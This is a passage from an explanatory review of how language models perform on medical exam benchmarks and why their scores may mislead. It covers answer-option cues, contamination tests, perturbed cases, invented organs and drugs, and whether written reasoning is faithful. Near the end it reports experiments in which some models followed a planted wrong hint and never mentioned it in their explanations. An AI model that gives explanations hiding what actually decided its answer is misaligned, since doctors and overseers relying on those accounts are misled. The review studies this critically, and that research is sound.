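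More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out statements that were false in any context, or tried to work out what the question was. When a model inferred a question and then answered correctly, its question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. Shallow strategies were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This evidence depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model chose its answer. The reasoning passed some basic checks, but they can't prove that it does.

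The same kind of inference is possible in medicine. A doctor who sees only *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum* might guess that the question is about white cells in the urine with a negative culture, because the first three can all cause that. She would need to know a lot of medicine to guess this, and she still couldn't tell which option was correct, because that depends on whether the patient has had symptoms for three days or four months.

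A much simpler cue is how often people write about each option. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether correct answers tend to be more commonly mentioned concepts. For each question, they used the options together as a search query, retrieved the five closest passages from Wikipedia and matched each passage to the option it most resembled. The option with the most passages counted as the most prevalent. Always choosing it would give these scores:

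| Question set | Most prevalent option | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| General science, 4 options | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Biological psychology, 4 options | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Biological psychology, 3 options | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| Immunology and drugs, 4 options | 27.4% | 25.0% |

The last set, from a university pharmacy programme, is the closest to medicine. It has 489 questions, few enough that chance alone could easily produce a gain of 2.4 points. The cue also almost vanished when the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a larger and more varied collection of text. They didn't test whether any model uses the cue, and even if one did, it would explain very little of a score of 80% or 90%. For the man with painful urination, the cue might well favour tuberculosis, which people have written about far more than chlamydia.

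The researchers also asked 106 people which option in each set most members of the public would recognise. The correct answers were generally no more recognisable than the wrong ones, and the prevalent terms were sometimes less recognisable. A person who picks the most familiar word would therefore not benefit from this cue, but a model that learned from text might.

The method is open to doubt because it searches for all the options at once, which favours passages about whatever they have in common. Exam writers often start from the correct answer and look for wrong ones that resemble it, so the correct answer may be the most central of the four rather than the most common.

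### Reconstructing the hidden question

Nananukul and Kejriwal also used the options alone, but to look for signs that models had memorised the exams. They showed each model the four options, said what kind of exam they came from and asked it to reconstruct the question. The judge accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same knowledge as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, on 9.3%.

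Models did better on the questions they could reconstruct. With options, they answered 88.4% of those correctly and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Without options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The researchers describe this as a memorisation effect that doubles when the options are removed. But the doubling comes from measuring the gap in points, and high scores leave less room for a gap. The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about 1.8 times as high on the reconstructed questions in both formats.

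Easy questions could produce the same pattern without any memorization. If the options are insulin, glucagon, cortisol and growth hormone, many people could write a plausible question and also answer it. A good test of this, in the paper's supplement, compares different models on the same question. Models that reconstructed the question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The link between reconstruction and accuracy therefore seems to come from differences between questions, not from some models having memorized questions that others hadn't.

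The reconstructions also look more like inference than memory. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 reconstructions that the judge had accepted. Both classified 107 as something a model could infer from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail from an original question. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the models writing the reconstructions had instructions to keep the question as short as possible and not to invent patient details. A model that remembered a detail such as the trip to Cancún would have had little reason to include it.

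Most correct answers were to questions that the model couldn't reconstruct. Depending on the model, questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct made up 55.9% to 71.0% of the total, and those it both answered correctly and reconstructed made up 6.9% to 25.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88.6% on the questions it couldn't reconstruct, almost the same as its overall score of 89.8%.

Memory may still have played a part in those answers. An exam question leads from the patient to the answer, and a model could have learned that connection without being able to work backwards from four options to the patient. Because a model can reconstruct a question it hasn't memorised and fail to reconstruct one it has, reconstruction is a poor measure of how much a score depends on memorised questions.

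### Looking for memory more directly

Contamination is common in public question sets. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), an audit of Meta's Llama 2 found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, and OpenAI's researchers flagged over 90% of the examples in some of the sets they used to test GPT-3. Developers of the newest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

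One test for whether a model was trained on a question set compares the probability the model assigns to the set in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled copies. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes this test, which Oren and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model that wasn't trained on the set should assign every order the same probability. If it assigns the published order a higher probability, it was probably trained on the set. The test requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

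Nananukul and Kejriwal instead gave their models the first half of 180 questions and asked them to finish the text. In one version, the prompt named the question set and asked for the exact wording. In the other, it said only that the text was a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the set should do better when given its name. The overlap with the real second half was practically the same in both versions, at 22.4 and 22.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Close copies were rare, with 10 in 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the set and 4 when it didn't.

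This is fairly good evidence against word-for-word memory, but a model could remember that a young man with these urine results has chlamydia without remembering the question's wording. New questions avoid this problem. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities, so researchers can test a model on cases that appeared after its training ended. The MedBullets questions were once new too, but they were online long before developers trained the 2026 models.

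Hiding a single wrong option may be a better way to detect memorization than hiding the whole question. In a 2024 experiment that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, which it did with the exact wording 57% of the time. Some missing options are easy to infer, such as the last of four true-or-false combinations, but the writer of a medical question could usually have chosen from dozens of wrong diagnoses. This suggests that GPT-4 had seen many of the questions, but it doesn't show how many GPT-4 would have got wrong if it hadn't seen them.

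## Altering the patient or inventing the medicine

Hiding the answer options shows how much a model relies on them. To test whether it also uses the facts about the patient, researchers change those facts. A model that uses them should change its answer when an added fact is decisive but not when it is irrelevant. Some researchers have also invented a gland or a drug, so that no model can already know the answer. Irrelevant details lower small models' scores considerably and larger models' scores by a few points. On questions where one fact rules out the usual answer, models from late 2024 scored far below a small group of physicians, while the best models of 2025 scored about the same or slightly higher. The exam on an invented gland gives the clearest evidence that models can earn marks without knowing the subject.

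### Irrelevant details in a case

Patients tell doctors many things unrelated to their illness. To imitate this, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, removed the answer options from 512 diagnostic questions in MedQA, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten everyday sentences for each case, and scattered these through the text.

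In one case, a 61-year-old man has failing kidneys and a purplish, net-like discolouration of his feet two weeks after doctors used a catheter to place a stent in his heart arteries. The altered version adds that he likes documentaries, works as an accountant, has bought a fishing boat and recently had granite countertops installed. The diagnosis is still cholesterol embolism, in which the catheter dislodges fatty material that blocks small blood vessels.

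Nine models answered both versions three times:

| Model | Original cases | With ten irrelevant sentences | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 9.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | 28.6% | 6.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 34.9% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | 36.2% | 4.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 59.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | 57.8% | 3.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 2.4 |
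| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 1.5 |

Every model did worse with the extra sentences, though the last three drops were not statistically significant. The significance tests are rough. They don't account for the matched pairs, which makes a real effect harder to detect. But they also seem to count the three runs as separate cases, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant.

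The researchers checked whether the content of the sentences mattered or only their length. When they replaced the ten sentences with blank characters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.0%, the same as on the original cases. One irrelevant sentence lowered its score by 3.5 points, and five lowered it as much as ten. Ten sentences in a single block did less harm than ten scattered ones.

Llama's explanation of the stent case shows how a detail can mislead a model. The model diagnosed scleroderma renal crisis, a rare kidney complication of an autoimmune disease, and blamed silica from the granite countertops. The diagnosis is poor, but the link has some basis, because granite contains silica and people who breathe in silica dust at work have a higher risk of scleroderma. A careful doctor might ask whether the man had cut the stone himself. A clinician who reviewed 51 of the altered cases judged all the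 added sentences insignificant, but doctors do ask about jobs, hobbies and travel when a diagnosis is unclear. The countertops may not have been the only cause of the mistake, since the model also misread the biopsy as typical of scleroderma.

Changes in style lowered scores less. When a program replaced common words with abbreviations from clinical notes, the largest drop was 3.9 points, and DeepSeek-R1's score didn't drop at all. Some of the resulting text would slow a doctor down too, because the program shortened "she" to "sh" and "temperature" to "tm". Rewriting the cases in a chatty style, with "uh" and "you know", lowered scores by at most 3.6 points.

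*MedFuzz* (Ness, Helm and colleagues, 2024) took a more aggressive approach, repeatedly altering exam questions to push a model into a mistake. Cai and colleagues object that these alterations can change a question's clinical content. After enough changes, the model's new answer might be correct.

### Two names for the same drug

Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same painkiller, so swapping the names should make no difference. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA, using physician-annotated pairs. Scores fell by 1% to 10%. The researchers suspect contamination, because widely used training datasets contain the test questions. Memorizing a question helps a model less when a drug in it has a different name.

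Unfamiliar names could have the same effect even if a model had memorised no questions. A doctor who trained abroad may know a drug well but not recognise its American brand name. But a model can also fail to use information it has learned. *When helpfulness backfires*, which draws on 550 of the same name pairs, reports that models did not reliably resist illogical requests about drugs, even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw.

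Some brand names also carry clinical information. Companies have sold bupropion as Wellbutrin for depression and as Zyban for quitting smoking. If a question says a man with a cough takes Zyban, he probably smokes or used to. Replacing the name with "bupropion" removes that clue, so a good reasoner might rank lung cancer lower.

### The tone of a patient's message

An anxious or badly typed message can describe the same illness as a calm, tidy one. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered messages from Reddit users and questions about cancer patients in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typos or making the language more colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, decided whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral.

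The advice about managing at home changed the most. Colourful language raised the rate of changed recommendations by 12.9 points, and extra spaces raised it by 6.4. Extra spaces contain no information about the patient, so this is the clearest sign that form alone affected the advice. This finding doesn't contradict the blank-character result in the diagnostic cases, because opposite changes can cancel out in a total score and decisions about home care are often borderline.

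The effect of colourful language is harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B made the messages 10% to 15% longer when it rewrote them, and the new words may have made some symptoms sound worse. A patient who writes that a headache is "killing" her has told the doctor something about its severity. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used a similar method to make patients "sound more unsure". But a man who isn't sure whether his chest pain spread to his arm gives weaker evidence of a heart attack than a man who is certain.

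*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared five models with ten physicians. The physicians made the same three decisions as the models, and no physician saw more than one version of a case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o matched it in 91.7% of the original cases and the physicians in 90.5%, though the physicians' figure is somewhat inflated because their own votes made up the majority. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. MedGemma 27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

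The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions. If the rewriting had changed anything medically important, the physicians should have noticed. Across four kinds of change in gender and tone, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.5, MedGemma lost 1.3 and Qwen lost 13.0. The paper gives an overall loss of 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, although its figures for the three decisions average 10.9.

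This is good evidence that wording affected the models beyond any change in clinical meaning, but the check is coarse. It counts a three-to-none vote and a two-to-one vote as the same decision, even if the new wording made one physician change sides. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but this is weak evidence of their stability because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were stable.

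The direction of the effect also varies. In the 2025 experiment, altered messages tended to lead to less care. In the 2026 experiment, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and the changes often widened the gap. These results fit general unreliability better than token bias. Most of the nine models in the two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be steadier.

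### Misleading suggestions

For an older test, BiasMedQA, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) wrote seven sentences that recommend a wrong answer, each modelled on a bias that affects doctors, and added them to the 1,273 MedQA test questions (*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*). One sentence says that most of the model's colleagues favour the wrong option, and another says that the model was previously confident in that option.

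GPT-4 scored 72.7% on the original questions and about 5 points less on average with the misleading sentences. The claim about colleagues lowered its score by 14 points and the claim about its earlier confidence by only 0.2. Llama 2 70B lost 20.1 points on average. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives an average loss of 17.8 in one place and 37.4 in another. The larger number may be a relative loss, since 17.8 points is 36% of the model's original score of 49.7%.

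But some of these sentences are evidence. A doctor whose colleagues all favour a different diagnosis should reconsider, and a statement that doctors usually diagnose such cases as pneumonia is information about how common pneumonia is. These two kinds of sentence had the largest average effects, 24.9 and 18.2 points. The models may have given them too much weight, but some weight was reasonable. Other sentences hardly make sense. For example, in a diagnosis question, one template would produce a sentence saying that the hospital "has been using" lupus for the past ten years.

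Showing GPT-4 one bad and one good response to a misleading sentence raised its average to 75.2%. This is higher than its score on the original questions, so the examples may have helped it with exam questions in general as well as with the bias.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated version, in which one AI agent inserts sentences like those in BiasMedQA and another replaces a measurement with an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C. Ignoring that impossible value would be a mistake, because the right response is to question the measurement.

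### When one fact rules out the usual answer

A model can do well on tests that add irrelevant details by ignoring anything unusual. That strategy lowers its score on the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 questions that Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In each question, a familiar cue suggests a habitual response, but something else in the case makes that response wrong.

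The Einstellung effect occurs when a habit blocks a better solution. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins had people measure out water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same long method, they got jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure out 20. Many filled the 49-unit jar, poured off 23 and then poured off 3 twice, though they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3 once.

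In the best-known mARC question, a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, has become drowsy. Anticoagulants make bleeding more likely, so a doctor would normally worry about a bleed in the brain and order a CT scan of the head. But this patient also has anencephaly, a condition that the question treats as the complete absence of a brain. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, write the argument in logical notation, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

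- brain bleed → brain present
- anencephaly → ¬brain present
- therefore, anencephaly → ¬brain bleed

The correct answer is to obtain more clinical information rather than order the habitual CT scan, because something other than a bleed must explain the drowsiness, which may not be new. GPT-4o's incorrect answer cited the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a possible sign of a bleed. But an abnormal EEG is expected in a patient without a brain.

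The logic is sound, but the case is medically odd. Babies with anencephaly lack most of the brain but usually have a brainstem, and nearly all die within days of birth, yet Kim and colleagues say that none of the patients in mARC are newborns or infants. A doctor reading this case might reasonably suspect a mistake in the records. The researchers accept that such cases are unlikely in practice and say they aim to expose failures of reasoning.

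Other questions are closer to ordinary care. Some leave out a fact the doctor would need before acting, and some give a test result beyond the usual cutoff in a patient for whom that cutoff doesn't apply. One question describes a blood pressure reading taken at a site where it can't be valid. OpenAI's o1 chose to repeat the measurement and claimed, incorrectly, that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

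### From 52% to 75%

In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models, at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly more than any model. Some medical models scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer, and their scores are weak evidence about habit.

Shidara and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75.1% and the physicians again averaged 66%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also did not differ significantly from the physicians. GPT-5.1's answer identified the blood pressure reading as unreliable and based treatment on the patient's clinical condition.

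This is hard to explain if LLMs can only follow common patterns in text, because the researchers wrote the questions to defeat that strategy and the models still improved by more than 20 points. But the result doesn't show that the models reason as well as physicians.

The human sample is too small to show whether a model performs as well as physicians in general. The two papers report identical human results, so they probably describe the same five people: three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question, and the questions also covered fields such as neurosurgery, eye disease and obstetrics. The 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from 55% to 75%, so a model that doesn't differ significantly from them could still be several points better or worse than physicians in general.

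Claude's much narrower interval, from 73.8% to 76.3%, mainly reflects how much its score varied over 15 runs on the same questions. For a new set of 100 similar questions, the margin would be about 8 points either way. The order of the options can also matter, as it did when Warner and colleagues tested Grok 4 on this set, which they call M-ARC.

The questions also reflect their writers' ideas about which habits people and models have. Three physicians judged whether the questions were reasonable for a medical graduate, but nobody has formally confirmed that the questions produce the Einstellung effect. No question is paired with a version in which the patient has a normal brain and the CT scan is correct, so a wrong answer could come from habit, missing knowledge or a different reading of the case. A correct answer could come from general caution, since 53 of the 100 questions offer the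 option of seeking more information. If that option is usually correct, a model that tends to choose it would do well without detecting the decisive fact.

Claude may also have seen some of the questions in training, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers published the questions on GitHub, where developers may have collected them as training data, and the 2026 paper reports no test for contamination. Claude's score of 75% makes it unlikely that it had memorised the whole answer key.

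### The questions most physicians missed

On each of 20 questions, at least three of the five physicians answered wrongly. The physicians' accuracy on these was 36%, compared with 73% on the other 80. Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% of the 20, consistently wrong on 25% and inconsistent on the rest. The best five models were consistently right on 55% to 70%. Shidara and colleagues interpret this as evidence that strong models can avoid mistakes that people make.

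But chance alone would produce a set like this. Suppose that all 100 questions are equally hard and that each physician independently misses 34% of them. The probability that at least three out of five miss a given question is:

10 × 0.34³ × 0.66² + 5 × 0.34⁴ × 0.66 + 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.22

We would therefore expect about 22 such questions. The physicians' expected accuracy would be 35% on those and 75% on the rest, which is almost exactly what happened. The 20 questions may not be especially hard for people, and five other physicians might have missed a different 20. Any test-taker of similar ability would look better than the original five on questions the researchers chose because those five did poorly on them.

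Consistent answers on this set are also weak evidence that the answer key is correct. Kim and colleagues argue that models would answer flawed questions inconsistently, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of the 20 questions and consistently wrong on 40%. But a model could consistently choose a defensible answer that the key marks as wrong.

### An exam on an invented gland

A model may already know the answer to any real exam question. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, removed that possibility by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions from it. The final test has 488 four-option questions, in English and French.

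The models averaged 63.8% without access to the textbooks. Two physicians, also without the textbooks, answered 100 of the questions and each scored 27%, about what random guessing would produce. They said they had mostly guessed because the questions relied on invented terms and facts.

The textbooks alone determine the correct answers. A model that hasn't read them can beat the 25% expected from guessing only by using the wording of the question and options, what it knows about exams, or similarities to real medicine. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options, so almost half of its advantage over guessing required no information about the patient. Asking it to reason step by step made practically no difference.

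The model's explanations suggest some of the cues it used. It preferred one option because highly specific answers "are often correct" when the others are generic. It chose another because that option seemed the most "constructed" and resembled the way exam writers tie a new mechanism to a treatment. In other cases, the model made up facts about the gland, which usually led to a wrong answer.

Two medical models trained on multiple-choice questions, one of them exclusively, did better in English than Mistral 7B, the model they were built on. Knowledge of real diseases should help little with questions about an imaginary gland, so the models had probably learned exam technique. They did no better than Mistral 7B in French, so the technique may have depended on English wording.

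Some above-chance answers reflect sensible inference. DeepSeek-V3 treated "Glianorexiditis", an autoimmune disease of the gland, as similar to real autoimmune diseases. A doctor reading about a newly discovered gland would do the same, and would sometimes be right. But the two physicians had this knowledge too and still scored no better than chance, so medical analogy probably doesn't explain most of the models' scores. The comparison is weak, though, because it rests on two people who mostly guessed.

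The larger problem is that LLMs wrote the textbooks, the questions and the wrong options, so other LLMs may find the correct answers easy to predict. For example, the model writing the exam might invent the same kind of hormone name as the model taking it would, or put more detail into the correct option than into the others. Griot and colleagues used two models as writers to guard against the quirks of either one, but this doesn't remove habits that the two share. Human-written questions may contain fewer of these cues, so the 63.8% can't be applied directly to MedQA.

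Even if it could, cues would explain only a small part of the highest exam scores. Suppose cues let a model get 64% right on the questions it can't otherwise answer. To score 95%, it would still need to know or work out the answers to about 86% of all the questions, because 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.64 ≈ 0.95. If it guessed blindly instead of using cues, it would need to know or work out about 93%, so cues this strong could make a model look several points better than it is.

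No one appears to have published a rerun with newer models, or an exam on an imaginary organ in which people wrote all the questions. Such an exam would help show how much of the effect comes from LLMs recognising each other's style.

### Drugs that don't exist

Invented drugs test whether a model can detect that it has no information about a drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined made-up beginnings with real drug endings to create names such as "dimicillin", whose ending, "-cillin", marks penicillin antibiotics such as ampicillin. As a control, they replaced the real ending with a meaningless one, as in "dimiglimto".

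Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, answered multiple-choice and open questions about such names. They were more likely to treat a name as a real drug if it had a real ending. In the multiple-choice test, larger models were more likely to choose the definition that fitted the ending, even though "non-existent drug" was an option. In the open questions, two medical models, HuatuoGPT and Meditron3 7B, often treated even the meaningless names as real medicines.

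It is reasonable to guess a drug's class from the ending of its name. The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings so that doctors can recognise a drug's class, and a pharmacist would also guess that dimicillin was an antibiotic. The mistake is to describe dimicillin's uses as established facts. A model also can't rule out that an unfamiliar drug exists, because regulators may have approved it after the model's training ended. A good answer would be that the name is unfamiliar but its ending suggests a penicillin.

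The researchers also measured how much the ending contributes to a model's answers about real drugs. They compared the probability of the correct definition for four versions of each name. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | invented | real | 0.70 |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | 0.20 |
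| dimiglimto | invented | invented | 0.10 |

The full name raises the probability by 0.80 over the entirely invented one. The ending alone raises it by 0.60, so its score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The beginning alone raises it by 0.10, so its score is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The researchers interpret the remaining 0.125, which comes from the combination of the two, as knowledge of that particular drug.

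Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 12% to 18% of the 653 drugs. For another 51% to 59%, it showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge. The largest models probably know far more about individual drugs.

Models can still make similar mistakes when a name has no pharmaceutical ending. Mo and colleagues cite Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, as finding that LLMs have mistaken Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Step-by-step prompting generally made the ten models more cautious about invented names, but also slightly less likely to recognise real drugs.

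## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's explanation usually names the findings that supposedly led to its answer, but it can be convincing and still leave out what actually decided the answer. When researchers gave three leading models of 2025 a wrong hint, the models usually followed it, and two of them never mentioned it. Testing a model with changed patient details is harder than reading its explanation, but it shows which facts the answer depends on. Other researchers study the computation inside models, and one such experiment has found what may be a short diagnostic inference.

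### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model chooses chlamydia for the man with painful urination and writes that white cells in the urine and a negative culture after unprotected sex suggest this infection. The explanation is medically sound, and it is also faithful if those findings led the model to chlamydia. If the model instead recalled the answer from its training data and then listed findings that fit, the same explanation would be unfaithful, and a reader could not tell from the text.

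LLMs have learned from many textbook explanations and can argue fluently for almost any answer, so doctors' approval of an explanation doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article about the diagnostic system Dr. CaBot, reports that five internists rated the system's written reasoning higher than that of human doctors. They weren't told which was which, and identified the source correctly only 26% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate answers by GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that patients had posted online. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three models scored almost the same for logical consistency (4.10, 4.06 and 4.02), although their scores for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 to 4.03.

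The structure of a model's written reasoning may be little help in judging whether its diagnosis is right. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converts models' written diagnoses into diagrams of findings, possible diseases and the links between them. The similarity between two models' diagrams was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong.

### Removing the facts that an explanation cites

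Afolabi and colleagues tried to test faithfulness directly. The same three models answered 100 MedQA questions, gave up to five reasoning steps for each, and supported each step with a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

They used three main measures. Causal density is the average share of a question's reasoning steps whose removal changed the answer. The damage rate is the average share of removals that made the answer wrong, counting only questions the model originally got right. The rescue rate is the average share of removals that corrected an originally wrong answer.

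| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after removals | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

About nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues also found that the rescue rate was higher than the damage rate for every model, and concluded that removals helped more often than they harmed. They regard both results as likely evidence, though not proof, that the explanations were often unfaithful.

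Removing cited facts did more harm than good for all three models, which is why their accuracy fell. The claim that removals mostly helped is wrong because the damage and rescue rates apply to very different numbers of questions. For GPT-5, a 5% damage rate on 92 questions is about 4.6 answers lost, while a 31% rescue rate on 8 questions is about 2.5 gained. For Claude, the figures are about 9.5 lost and 2 gained. The paper's text puts Claude's fall at only 1 point, but its damage and rescue rates imply a fall of about 8, as its table shows.

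A rescue isn't a sign that the explanation was unfaithful. The model that attributed a man's kidney failure to granite countertops might have found the right diagnosis if the countertops had been removed from the question. Its explanation would then have correctly identified what misled it. Some rescues may also be chance, since a model that got a close question wrong may get it right on a second attempt. The researchers didn't repeat the unaltered questions to measure how often this happens, and each rescue rate is based on only 8 to 14 questions.

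### Why most removals should change nothing

The low causal density is more interesting, but good reasoning could also produce it. The paper's example is a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells that contain large bubbles with microbes in them. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited disorder that affects immune cells and pigment. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, none of the other four options would explain the silver hair.

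Most exam cases contain this kind of redundant evidence. For the man with painful urination, chlamydia would remain the best option if the case omitted either the unprotected sex or the culture, but not both. A doctor who used both facts would therefore give the same answer with either one removed, so her causal density could be zero.

The experiment also changed the question rather than the reasoning. The model wrote a new explanation each time, so the result shows whether the answer depended on a particular fact, but not whether it depended on the step written about that fact. To test the written step, a researcher could keep the question the same, insert a mistake into the chain of thought and have the model continue from there, as Lanham and colleagues did with general questions in 2023. If the answer follows the mistake, it must depend on the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret,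 because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

By default, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length before they reply, in a chain of thought that users can't see in full. So the steps that Afolabi and colleagues tested were probably a short account written after most of the reasoning was done.

A control with uncited text would have made the result much easier to interpret. If removing a cited fact changed 10% of answers and removing an equally long uncited passage changed 1%, the explanations would be identifying facts that affected the answers, even though few answers changed. If both changed 10%, the citations would reveal little about what affected the answers. Replacing a fact would be a stronger test than deleting it. For example, if a faithful model chose chlamydia partly because the symptoms had lasted three days, it should become less sure when the duration is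 changed to four months, and its explanation should give the duration as the reason.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions. The hint named the correct option in one version and a wrong option in the other. They measured how often the model chose the hinted option, and used a program to search its explanation for phrases such as "according to the hint". With a wrong hint, the results were:

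| Model | Accuracy with no hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These same models almost never copied a pattern in the position of the answers. Correct hints raised their accuracy to 99% or 100%. Claude didn't mention the correct hint in any of its 100 explanations, so it seems to have mentioned hints mainly when they conflicted with the case. It followed wrong hints about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them.

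The 74% to 85% is best read as a measure of deference to the user. The prompt stated as a fact that B was correct, and a student told this by an examiner would probably choose B too. Such deference would be dangerous if a doctor asked for a second opinion and mentioned her own mistaken diagnosis, but following the hint doesn't show that a model lacks the clinical reasoning to work out the answer.

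GPT-5's failure to acknowledge the hint is harder to excuse. Its accuracy fell by 65 points, so the hint must have decided most of its wrong answers, yet its explanations never mentioned it. A faithful model could have rejected the hint on clinical grounds, or chosen B and stated that the findings supported A. The program may have missed a few indirect references, and the hint may have appeared in the hidden chains of thought, but a patient or doctor would see only the explanation.

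This is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the redactions are, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. It shows that an explanation can omit what decided the answer, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions, where no one has supplied an answer.

### Faulty questions and faulty reasoning

Written reasoning can still help show where a model went wrong, provided the question is sound. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 had missed to the websites they came from. They found that 26 (41%) were faulty. Fourteen had lost a figure that candidates needed, and the websites had since corrected ambiguities in the other 12. One of these 12 describes an infant with a heart murmur and trouble feeding. The corrected version adds muscle spasms, which point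 to a missing piece of chromosome 22 rather than to the mother's drinking.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 questions, even though one question refers to a missing graph. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out problems with six. A model that works from the evidence should notice when an essential piece is missing, although an exam prompt that requires a letter as the answer discourages comments. Liu and colleagues checked only o1's errors. The questions with missing figures that o1 answered correctly would be more revealing, because it would have needed a guess, a cue or memory to get them right.

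They then classified o1's 37 remaining errors by reading its explanations:

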